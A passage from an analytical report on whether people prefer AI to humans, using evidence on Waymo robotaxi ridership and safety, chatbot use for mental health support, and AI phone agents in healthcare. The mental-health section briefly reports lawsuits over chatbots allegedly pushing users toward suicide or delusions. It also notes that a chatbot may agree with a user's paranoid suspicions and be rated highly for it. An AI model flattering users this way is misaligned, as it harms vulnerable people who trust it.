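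Fear of harassment also affects both quality and the human premium. Well-behaved drivers would remove the danger, but passengers can't know in advance how a driver will behave. In the USC survey of Los Angeles County, women were more likely to rate driverless taxis as safe from harassment or crime than to rate Uber or Lyft rides that way. If better screening of drivers would reassure these women, their worry is about quality, but if they would still rather not ride alone with a stranger, their human premium is negative.

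There is some evidence that Waymo's appeal outlasts its novelty. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used credit card data to measure how many customers came back 13 quarters after their first ride. The share was over 33% for Waymo, 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo retention leads Uber, Lyft as it expands coverage area* concludes that customers see the service as more than a novelty. But people who had been customers for over three years by January 2025 were among Waymo's very first riders, and were probably unusually enthusiastic.

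Waymo expects some people to ride often. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes an invitation-only plan with priority matching, free cancellations and 10% of fares back as credit. A rider would have to spend at least about $300 a month, such as by taking 15 rides at $20 each, for the credit alone to cover the fee.

### Ridership by city

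Waymo's ridership grew tenfold in about two years, from 50,000 paid rides a week in 2024 to 500,000 in April 2026, according to Asplund. Growth has since slowed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, November 2026) still put the figure at more than half a million a week. Waymo had aimed for a million by the end of the year.

Nearly nine in ten of those rides were in three metropolitan areas. The table combines Asplund's ridership estimates from spring 2026 with September fleet figures from Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

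| Area | Rides per week | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | about 250,000 | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Phoenix | about 100,000 | over 500 | 350 |
| Los Angeles | about 90,000 | over 900 | over 120 |
| Austin | no estimate | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | no estimate | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | no estimate | over 200 | 100 |

Herger's estimate of 4 million trips a month is probably much too high. It assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, but *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing about 288,000 rides a week in all of California in July and August, or roughly 1.3 million a month. Half a million rides a week nationwide is about 2.2 million a month.

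### Market share in San Francisco

Estimates of Waymo's share depend on which trips they include.

| Date | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 22% | 55% | 22% | Rides that start and end in Waymo's area |
| Early January 2025 | over 14% | under 55% | 31% | All ride-hailing dollars in the city's market |
| Spring 2025 | 27% | not reported | not reported | Rides that start and end in Waymo's area |
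| Spring 2026 | about 25% | 55% | not reported | Not specified |

The first row comes from Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025), the second from Earnest Analytics, the third from The Star and the last from Asplund. Molla notes that the 27% overstates Waymo's share of the whole city's market because it leaves out trips to places Waymo did not serve, such as the airport. Leaving out those trips makes the figure a better measure of preference, though, since someone going to the airport could not have chosen a Waymo.

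Where people could choose either a Waymo or a human driver, Waymo had about a quarter of rides despite its higher fares. This is far above the 9% of Americans who chose a driverless taxi in YouGov's poll at equal price and convenience. But Waymo's share of rides can be higher than its share of customers if its customers ride more often. For example, if 10 customers each take 15 Waymo rides and 90 customers each take 5 Uber rides, Waymo has 150 of the 600 rides, or 25%, with only 10% of the customers.

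Waymo's riders seem to be heavy users of ride-hailing. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow established Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the Bay Area. The 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 had averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips in the first half, compared with 12.9 among 9,493 people who never used Waymo.

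### Whether Waymo replaces rides with drivers

It is less clear how many Waymo rides replace rides with human drivers. Earnest Analytics found that Uber customers who tried Waymo spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo ride and $174 four quarters after it. The drop could reflect substitution, but the comparison has no control group, so spending may have fallen for other reasons.

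YipitData found that between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among people who had started using Waymo and by 13.2% among those who had not. The Waymo users' total number of ride-hailing trips rose by 11%, while the other group's total fell. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the Waymo users replaced almost no Uber rides with Waymo and used it mostly for extra trips, which they might otherwise have made on foot, by bus or in their own car, or not at all.

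However, people chose whether to use Waymo, and those who did may have been travelling more anyway. Earnest Analytics found that customers' spending on Uber had risen by 7.2% in the year before their first Waymo ride. Without Waymo, their Uber trips might have grown or fallen less, so the similar declines could hide a switch from Uber to Waymo. YipitData also excluded Waymo rides booked through Uber.

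Underscore SF reports that Uber and Lyft drivers blame Waymo for a large fall in requests, although the number of drivers in the region also rose during and after the pandemic. Waymo's growing market share does not show that it is taking rides from these drivers, because Uber's share would fall even if no Waymo ride replaced an Uber or Lyft ride.

An extra ride can still reveal a preference between robotaxis and human-driven cars. Someone who takes a Waymo instead of walking has also chosen it over a cheaper Uber. Using a service because no human is available doesn't reveal that kind of preference.

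### Riders whom Uber matches with a Waymo

Uber's app allows a cleaner comparison between human drivers and robotaxis than market share does. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber may match a customer who orders an ordinary ride with a Waymo at the same price (*s* = 0). The customer can decline and ask for a human driver. Because both kinds of ride have the same price and use the same app, the share of customers who decline would be good evidence of how many people prefer a human driver to the current technology.

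Uber does not appear to have published how often customers accept a Waymo when offered one, but its ridership implies a minimum. Asplund reports that Waymos provide 20% of Uber rides in Austin. If Uber offered a Waymo for every trip, customers accepted 20% of the offers. If it offered one for half of the trips, they accepted 40%. Both figures are well above the 9% in YouGov's poll.

Frequent customers count more than once here too, and Uber's customers in Austin may like new technology more than the average American does. Accepting a robotaxi match is also easier than seeking one out, because declining may mean a longer wait. So with an acceptance rate of 40%, many of the people who accept might prefer a human driver if one were equally close.

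### Cheaper robotaxis in China

Baidu's robotaxi service in China, Apollo Go, charged less than human drivers did, so some passengers may have preferred a human driver and taken the robotaxi only to save money. Its ridership is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for driverless cars than the choices of people in San Francisco who pay extra for a Waymo.

Chinese riders mention advantages besides the basic fare. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one said that robotaxis "won't deliberately take detours". Another complained that human drivers, unlike Apollo Go, sometimes ask for an extra 5 or 10 yuan to cover an empty return trip. An honest human driver charging a fixed fare would satisfy both riders, so these advantages also count as quality.

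### The safety record

Robotaxis have had better safety records than human drivers in every large comparison so far. Waymo analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
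| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. To make the comparison fair, Waymo gave more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police, which the US road safety regulator estimates at 32% of injury crashes. That estimate is national and may be wrong for particular cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

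An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found a similar reduction. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares almost 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion miles by human drivers. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there.

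The results apply to a limited set of roads, since neither comparison covers freeways and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software and cars so often that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. An update could make the cars safer or introduce a new fault.

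Safety alone probably doesn't explain why people pay more for a Waymo. Its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, so choosing a Waymo avoids about 13 injury crashes per million rides, or one per 76,000 rides. A passenger would have to value avoiding one such crash at about $370,000 for that reduction to be worth $4.85 a ride. That is a lot, since most of these crashes are not serious and the injured person may be in another car or on the pavement. The calculation also assumes that Uber drivers crash as often as other drivers.

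Passengers' choices, however, depend on how safe they think the car is. An 82% reduction makes Waymo more than five times as safe as a human driver by this measure, more than the four to five times that Liu and colleagues found people wanted. Yet few Americans in YouGov's 2026 poll thought driverless cars were the safer choice. Some people who avoid Waymo might therefore change their minds if they knew and believed its record.

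### Pauses and recalls

Waymo has had repeated trouble with situations that human drivers usually handle easily. In early May 2026, it recalled about 3,800 cars because a software defect had led some of them onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reports. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with construction under way, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. Three days later, Waymo said it had suspended freeway rides nationwide and all service in Atlanta while it updated its software, Reuters reports in *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

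Waymo began gradually resuming freeway rides at the end of July, but the problem recurred. Three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It told Sataua that there were no collisions and nobody was hurt.

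These incidents are compatible with the low crash rates, since a car can be excellent at avoiding collisions and still misread traffic cones. But the crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they are no reassurance to someone worried about this kind of mistake.

### Demand after the incidents

If many riders are close to their quality threshold, bad news about safety should lower their opinion of *b* enough to make them switch to a human driver. Hubbard's counts of California rides before, during and after the summer freeway pause offer a rough test.

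| Period in 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California | Freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| April | 330,400 | Running |
| June | about 315,000 | Paused |
| July and August | about 288,000 | Paused until late July, then partly restored |
| September | about 357,000 | Restored further |

Ridership fell by about 5% between April and June and by another 9% in July and August. It then rose by 24% to a record, so if fear caused the summer decline, its effect on ridership was temporary.

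The loss of freeways is a more likely cause of the drop in ridership than fear. Long trips take more time without freeways, so Waymo's service got worse even for people who still trusted it. Fear would also probably have had its largest effect soon after the incidents in May, but ridership was lowest in July and August. Travel patterns may also have changed over the summer.

The number of rides is also an imperfect measure of paid demand. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that Waymo could not yet charge passengers in California for rides in its new car, the Ojai, because it was waiting for state approval. Free rides may have hidden part of the fall in paid demand. Waymo's fleet also kept growing, which usually shortens waits and could have attracted new riders even as others left.

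A better test would use only short trips on city streets, or cities where Waymo had never offered freeway rides. Those riders would have seen the same news without losing any service. The state's latest data end in September, so they don't cover riders' reactions to the November ban.

The evidence so far suggests that existing riders tolerate a good deal of bad news. YouGov similarly found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them would consider using it. Most riders can also judge by their own uneventful trips. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists only 13 complaints per 100,000 rides in California in the last quarter of 2025, although many dissatisfied customers probably stop riding without complaining. A crash that killed a passenger might have a much larger effect than cars that drove past cones and hurt nobody.

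### Who does not ride

Waymo served only 15 metropolitan areas by November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Even there, a customer may live outside the service area or need to travel beyond it. In 2025, for example, a San Franciscan could not take a Waymo to Oakland or the airport. Molla reports that Uber handles about 230 million trips a week worldwide, over 400 times as many as Waymo.

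Newer robotaxi services have few cars, so people who are willing to ride in one may still choose Uber to avoid a long wait. Herger lists only dozens of cars in each of Tampa, San Diego and Denver, where Waymo opened in September 2026 with service areas of 50 to 60 square miles. Someone in Tampa might open the app, see a 25-minute wait and order an Uber instead. According to state data, Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of requests in California in late 2025, but that figure leaves out customers who saw the wait and never made a request.

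Some people who could easily take a Waymo reject it because of the quality of the service. A passenger with heavy luggage may want a driver's help, and someone in a hurry may not want to wait. Others can't justify the higher fare. Batur and Pendyala found that older people rarely ride, but the ridership data don't show whether they fear the car, want a driver's help or seldom use taxis at all. People who would refuse at any price may not belong to any of these groups, and only a survey or a much more generous offer could identify them.

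A shortage of cars no longer seems to be the main limit on ridership in California. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles there without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo may have driven some of those miles to prepare for new service areas. But if it has more cars than it can fill at current fares, it will have to attract people who value the service less than its present riders. The discount they require would show how strongly they prefer a human driver, or how much worse they think the robotaxi is.

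## Use of chatbots for mental health support

A large number of people using chatbots for mental health support is weaker evidence of a preference for AI than a large number of Waymo rides. Waymo's passengers pay for a ride they could have taken with a human driver. People who discuss their troubles with a chatbot usually pay little or nothing, and some have no therapist they could see instead.

### How many people use chatbots this way

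Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support vary widely, partly because researchers define use differently. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults whether they had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a George Mason University survey that asked 507 adults a broader question, which included everyday stress. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda (2026) surveyed 1,805 adults under 50 from a commercial online panel and counted those who used AI for mental health concerns at least once in a typical week.

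*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) covers a Pew survey of teenagers.

| Survey | Who | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Adults | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
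| Open Minds | Adults | Managing stress, anxiety or other needs | 54% |
| Ueda | Ages 18–49 | Mental health concerns, at least weekly | 35% |
| McBain and colleagues | Ages 12–21 | Mental health advice, ever | 19% |
| Silberling | Teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |

KFF's 16% is probably the best estimate for adults, because most of its respondents came from a randomly recruited panel. KFF found that 28% of people under 30 had used AI for mental health over a whole year, so Ueda's 35% in a typical week looks high. People who take paid online surveys may also use chatbots more than most.

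Some headline figures cover only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a November study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe distress, almost half had. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. A third of 65% is about 22% of adults, which is much closer to KFF's figure than one in three is.

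Use among young people is growing quickly. In a survey by McBain's team in February and March 2025, 13.1% of 12- to 21-year-olds had used chatbots for mental health support, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*. A newer survey, led by Hao Yu, found that the share was 19.2% that November. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, a Harvard Gazette interview with Yu, calls this a 60% increase, but these figures give an increase of 47%.

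### Use and opinion

The public has a low opinion of mental health support from chatbots. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults.

| Using chatbots for | Do more to hurt | Do more to help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| Depression | 36% | 17% | 33% |
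| Stress | 29% | 22% | 31% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support and also the most likely to say chatbots hurt lonely people (49%, against 23% who say they help). Among people aged 65 and over, the most common answer is "not sure".

If 28% of young adults use chatbots for mental health and 49% think chatbots hurt lonely people, the two groups could be entirely separate, since they add up to only 77%, but some overlap is likely. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam may also think it is bad for a lonely person to talk to it all evening. Pew did not ask whether chatbots are worse than a therapist or worse than nothing, so the answers don't measure *b*, the AI's quality advantage over a human.

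Users are fairly content. In KFF's poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the responses, but only 27% were very satisfied. Of the young users in McBain and colleagues' survey, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. Dropouts can't explain these high ratings, because the surveys would still count people who tried AI once, found it useless and stopped.

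### Three explanations for heavy use

People may talk to chatbots because they prefer AI to a therapist, because they can't get or afford a therapist, or because they want something other than therapy. A researcher could help distinguish these reasons by offering a random half of chatbot users free sessions with a good therapist, starting that week. People who had lacked access would accept and rely less on the chatbot, while those who prefer AI would decline. People who want something other than therapy might also decline, so the researcher would have to find out whether those who declined would see a therapist if they had no chatbot.

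Without such an experiment, the most direct evidence is the reasons people give. KFF asked people who had used AI for any kind of health advice in the past year what their major reasons were. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey in which Gallup asked 5,660 adults a similar question about use in the past 30 days.

| Reason for using AI for health | KFF (major reason) | West Health (any reason) |
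|---|---|---|
| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted help outside normal hours | – | 42% |
| More comfortable looking things up privately | 36% | – |
| Too embarrassed to talk to a person | – | 18% |
| Could not afford a provider | 19% | 14% |
| Did not want to pay for a visit | – | 27% |
| Had no provider or could not get to one | 18% | 16% |

Only about a quarter of West Health's recent users had asked about mental health. Therapy usually takes many visits and involves more embarrassing subjects than a physical problem such as a sore knee, so cost and embarrassment may matter more for mental health than they appear to in the table.

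Some survey results suggest that people use chatbots for mental health support because they can't get a therapist. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, though some of that gap is due to age, since young people are more often uninsured. In West Health's survey, 32% of users with incomes under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Among AI users under 30 in KFF's survey, 38% said a major reason was that they had no provider or couldn't get an appointment.

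However, KFF's figures imply that roughly four in five people who use AI for mental health have insurance, because only about one in ten American adults is uninsured. Insurance doesn't guarantee that a nearby therapist has a free slot. Ueda found no consistent relationship between income and use. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that upper-income adults were more likely than others to use chatbots for health.

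In the same Pew report, 34% of all adults used chatbots for health, and 22% of all adults, or about two-thirds of those users, did so because chatbots were cheap or free. That share is far larger than the fifth or so who told KFF that they could not afford a provider. Many people evidently like a free service even though they could pay for a provider. In the choice rule, these people have a large price saving, *s*, so they may use a chatbot even if they also have a large human premium.

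People with experience of therapy are also more likely to use AI. Based on Ueda's tables, 43% of people currently seeing a professional used AI for mental health every week, compared with 39% of former clients and 24% of people who had never seen one. McBain and colleagues found a similar pattern among young people: those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for it. If 17% of the others used one, that would mean about 28% of this group did. This doesn't fit well with the team's earlier suggestion, reported in Black Belt News Network's *Many Teens, Young Adults Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Advice*, that chatbots appeal particularly to young people who are unlikely to get counselling. But people in distress seek more help of every kind, so among people who are equally unwell, access to counselling could still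 affect who uses chatbots. Yu told Powell that only half of those with mental health needs receive treatment.

**Preference for AI.** The best evidence that people use chatbots because they prefer them would be people choosing a chatbot when a therapist is available at the same price and time. Surveys of users can't show this, but they do show that most people rate AI lower than a professional. Ueda's respondents rated seeking help from each on nine seven-point scales, such as "useless" to "useful", and professionals scored 1.7 points higher on average. When Ueda asked other respondents to imagine having suicidal thoughts, the gap was 2.0 points.

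The exception was heavy users, who made up 5.5% of the sample and typically spent hours a week on these conversations. For general mental health concerns, they rated AI 5.56 and professionals 5.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They liked professionals about as much as everyone else did, but had a much higher opinion of AI. They may have become heavy users because they liked AI, or come to like it through use, as some of the people did whom Shi and colleagues asked to chat every day for a month.

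Fear of judgement is a reason to prefer AI even when a human is available, and it may apply to the 18% who were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Another 21% of West Health's users said a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. They may not object to humans in general and might return to one who listened. Rainie and Anderson report that users credited chatbots with better advice than they might have had from family or friends, which is a lower standard than advice from a trained therapist.

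If people use chatbots for something other than therapy, we would expect short and occasional conversations, practical questions, and people who keep their therapist as well. All three are common. Two-thirds of the AI users in Ueda's study used it on only one or two days a week, and nearly three-quarters spent at most half an hour on it on those days. In KFF's poll, 11% of adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 10% had compared treatments, and 7% had asked for help deciding whether to see a professional. The use that most resembles therapy is talking through personal concerns as one might with a companion, which 9% had done. That is a little over half of the 16% who had used AI for mental health at all.

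This last explanation probably applies to more people than the other two, but all three can apply to the same person. For example, someone might see a therapist every week, be unable to afford a second session, and prefer to discuss a humiliating date with a chatbot.

### Whether users see therapists less

Ueda asked the 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they began using AI for the same purpose.

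| AI users | See professionals less | About the same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| In therapy now (172) | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| In therapy only in the past (339) | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 51% | 37% | 12% |

This is the most direct evidence of substitution so far, but Ueda did not ask people who don't use AI whether their visits had fallen too. Therapy normally ends, so a client who completed a planned course of treatment in June would report fewer visits by October whether or not they had started using ChatGPT.

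The difference between current and former clients would appear even if AI had no effect. People who quit therapy after starting to use AI are former clients and will report fewer visits, while people who have just begun therapy are current clients and will report more. The result for heavy users is stronger evidence, but someone who lost their therapist when they changed jobs might have become a heavy user because of that loss.

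West Health asked more directly whether AI had caused people to skip care. Among recent users of AI for any health question, 14% said they had skipped a provider visit they would otherwise have made because of what the AI told them. More than half had used AI for research before or after seeing a doctor. Most people are bad at judging what they would have done otherwise, but 14% is a more plausible estimate of substitution in health care generally than Ueda's 28%. KFF found that 42% of those who used AI for mental health later saw a mental health professional. The other 58% includes people who gave up on treatment and people who only wanted sleep tips.

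Most people turn to family and friends for support. Ueda asked all 1,805 respondents to name up to three usual sources of support, and 60% named family, 58% friends and 19% generative AI tools. A single survey can't show whether the shares for family and friends used to be higher.

Parents and therapists may not notice a change either way. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young users had told nobody they asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

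### Revenue at online therapy companies

If chatbots were taking many clients from human therapists, companies that sell text and video therapy to people who pay for themselves should be the first to suffer. BetterHelp, the largest of these companies, is shrinking. Its owner, Teladoc Health, reported that BetterHelp's revenue fell 8% in the third quarter of 2025 (Teladoc Health, 2025) and 12%, to $212.6 million, in the second quarter of 2026 (Teladoc Health, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health trims 2026 revenue forecast amid challenges with BetterHelp insurance shift* reports that the number of paying users had fallen 11% in a year, to 346,000.

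Teladoc says BetterHelp lost some of its business from people paying cash because it began accepting insurance in 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Teladoc lowers revenue outlook amid BetterHelp demand headwinds*). Demand for insured therapy grew faster than expected, and in some markets 70% to 80% of customers wanted to use insurance. BetterHelp's insurance revenue rose from about $13 million to $22 million in one quarter, and would have risen further with enough therapists in the insurers' networks.

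A shortage of therapists would be surprising if people were leaving en masse for chatbots. It suggests that many people still want a human therapist but are very sensitive to the price. However, a free chatbot would presumably attract some of the same people, and Teladoc's managers have an obvious reason to tell investors about a change in payment rather than a free competitor. The revenue figures don't show where the 43,000 went. They may be seeing a therapist elsewhere through their insurance, talking to ChatGPT or doing without. A survey of people who cancelled would be cheap and far more informative.

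Talkspace, a rival that moved to insurance earlier, increased its revenue by about a quarter in 2024, while BetterHelp's revenue was falling. Both companies sold human therapy online and faced the same free chatbots, so the difference between them is another reason to think that how clients pay explains much of BetterHelp's decline.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Talkspace now also sells an AI guide called Tee, which it markets as a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots. It also gives clients podcasts after their sessions, and those who listen are 30% more likely to book another session. Keen clients are probably more likely both to listen and to return, so the podcasts may explain little of the difference. Still, AI can increase demand for human therapists if it keeps clients interested between appointments.

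### What happened to Woebot

Woebot was the best-known app designed specifically for therapy. It guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, using replies its staff had written in advance. About 1.5 million people had used it when the company closed it on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration, which had no clear route for apps that use large language models.

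The use of general chatbots for mental health support was rising at the time, so this doesn't show that customers rejected AI therapy. When Ueda's respondents named their usual sources of support, 343 chose generative AI tools and only 111 chose mental health chatbots. A company that says its app treats depression has to prove it to a regulator, but people can use ChatGPT for depression without such proof because its makers don't advertise it as a treatment. Customers may also see little reason to install a special app, and they may be right, since one such app did no better than ChatGPT in Kuta and colleagues' trial.

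### Harm that users may not notice

Yu told Powell that young people had attempted suicide after talking to AI about their mental health, and that there is little evidence on whether companies have kept their promises to install safeguards. Ueda cites a news report of seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusions. These failures of quality lower *b* only for customers who know about them.

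A user can't easily judge this risk from experience because, as with crashes, they learn almost nothing about a rare disaster from hundreds of uneventful conversations. Harmful advice in therapy can also be pleasant to receive. A chatbot that agrees with a user's suspicion that their friends are plotting against them may seem more understanding than a therapist who questions it, and the user may rate the chatbot highly for agreeing. In West Health's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe, but they could report only the advice they recognised as unsafe.

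In Ueda's survey, respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy chatbot users, after adjustment for symptoms and other characteristics. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT talked out of suicide and how many it made worse, so cautious customers have no equivalent of Waymo's crash statistics to consult.

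### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois restricts this choice the most. In August 2025 it banned companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. A client who prefers an AI therapist can't legally get one from a clinic, even if their human therapist agrees.

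Other states have been less strict. Nevada banned companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts what companies do with users' data. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and residents can still talk to ChatGPT about their depression. So the ban mainly removes products that present themselves as therapists, including any that clinicians have tested, and leaves the general chatbots that most people already use. Low use of AI therapy apps in Illinois from now on will therefore not be evidence of what residents prefer.

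The ban could nevertheless help researchers measure whether therapy apps replace human therapists. They could follow people who used an app before it withdrew from Illinois and compare them with similar people in a neighbouring state where it remained. If the Illinois group then booked more sessions with human therapists than the other group, the app had been replacing some of those sessions. If they instead moved to ChatGPT or stopped seeking help, the app had not been replacing sessions with human therapists.

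## AI nurses and care robots in hospitals and homes

Patients rarely choose between a human nurse and an AI. A hospital decides whether a person or an AI phones them after an operation, and a nursing home decides whether an aide or a machine lifts them out of bed. Researchers therefore have little direct evidence of such choices and rely mostly on surveys, ratings and counts of people who hang up on calls.

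People's preferences also differ greatly between the tasks that make up nursing.

| Task | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone follow-up and education | Hold whole conversations, explain how to prepare for a procedure, book appointments | Diagnose, prescribe, deal with urgent symptoms |
| Monitoring | Phone people who live alone, give reminders about medicine, watch for falls | Decide what an alarm means and go to help |
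| Lifting and washing | Help staff move people, help people walk or use the toilet | Most washing, dressing and feeding |
| Being with someone ill or dying | Provide some company in small trials | Nearly everything |

### Phone calls from an AI

Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, sells hospitals and insurers AI agents that talk to patients by phone. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), the company's researchers Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues report more than 10 million real patient calls, with an average rating of 8.95 out of 10. In August 2025, 0.26% of connected calls required an immediate transfer to a human, down from 1.22% in June. The transfer rate seems to count calls that needed a clinician, so it does not show how many patients would have liked to speak to one. The company had also been trying to reduce unnecessary transfers.

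The company's published research is less flattering. Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. In 51% of the calls, the patient hung up before the end. Those who finished gave an average rating of 8.79, but the AI asked for the rating at the end of the call, so people who had hung up could not give one. If they had given an average of 5, the overall average would have been about 6.9. Some people may also be too polite to give a low score directly to a caller, even an AI.

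WellSpan Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania and Maryland, used the company's agent for nearly 2 million conversations in 13 months. HealthLeaders reports that WellSpan took care to tell patients they were talking to an AI.

Two studies from outside the company tested simpler systems. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 103 patients in Sydney with an irregular heartbeat. Over six months, 82 of them received automated calls that asked about their symptoms and taught them about the condition, while the others had usual care. In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent called Dora phoned Dutch patients one week and four weeks after cataract surgery, in addition to their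 normal check-ups. Three of the seven researchers worked for Dora's maker.

| Programme | Patients | How many accepted or finished |
|---|---|---|
| WellSpan, incoming calls to clinics | Not reported | Under 3% refused to deal with the AI |
| WellSpan, coaching before a colonoscopy | 1,627 who had opted in | 31% completed full conversations |
| WellSpan, normal mammogram results | 11,000 | 46% answered and 25% completed the call |
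| Hippocratic AI, chronic care | 4,189 | 49% of calls completed |
| Sydney heart patients | 82 in the AI group | 4 of 7 contacts completed on average |
| Dutch cataract patients | 168 eligible | 66% agreed to join the study |

The under-3% figure is the closest to a refusal rate, and is similar to the 5% of job applicants who ended Jabarian and Henkel's AI interviews. But some callers may have accepted the AI only to avoid the queue. People who phone a clinic usually want an appointment, and before WellSpan introduced the AI, its call centres were short-staffed and patients waited a long time.

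An unfinished call may not be a refusal either. A woman who hears in the first minute that her mammogram is normal has little reason to stay on the line. Others may be busy or suspect a scam. None of these programmes had nurses make the same calls to a random half of the patients, so we don't know how many would have hung up on a nurse.

The cataract study shows how hard it is to judge whether an automated call is as good as a clinician's. At one week, Dora flagged possible problems in 51 of 87 patients, while the clinicians who phoned the same patients were concerned about only one. Dora had flagged that patient too, but one true case is far too few to show that its calls are safe. A clinic that relied on Dora would also have followed up 50 other patients unnecessarily. At four weeks, Dora did not flag four patients who turned out to need a change in their care. Three had no symptoms, and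 only an eye examination could detect their inflammation, so a nurse on the phone would presumably have missed it too. Patients rated Dora 2.46 out of 5 on whether it was equivalent to an in-person visit.

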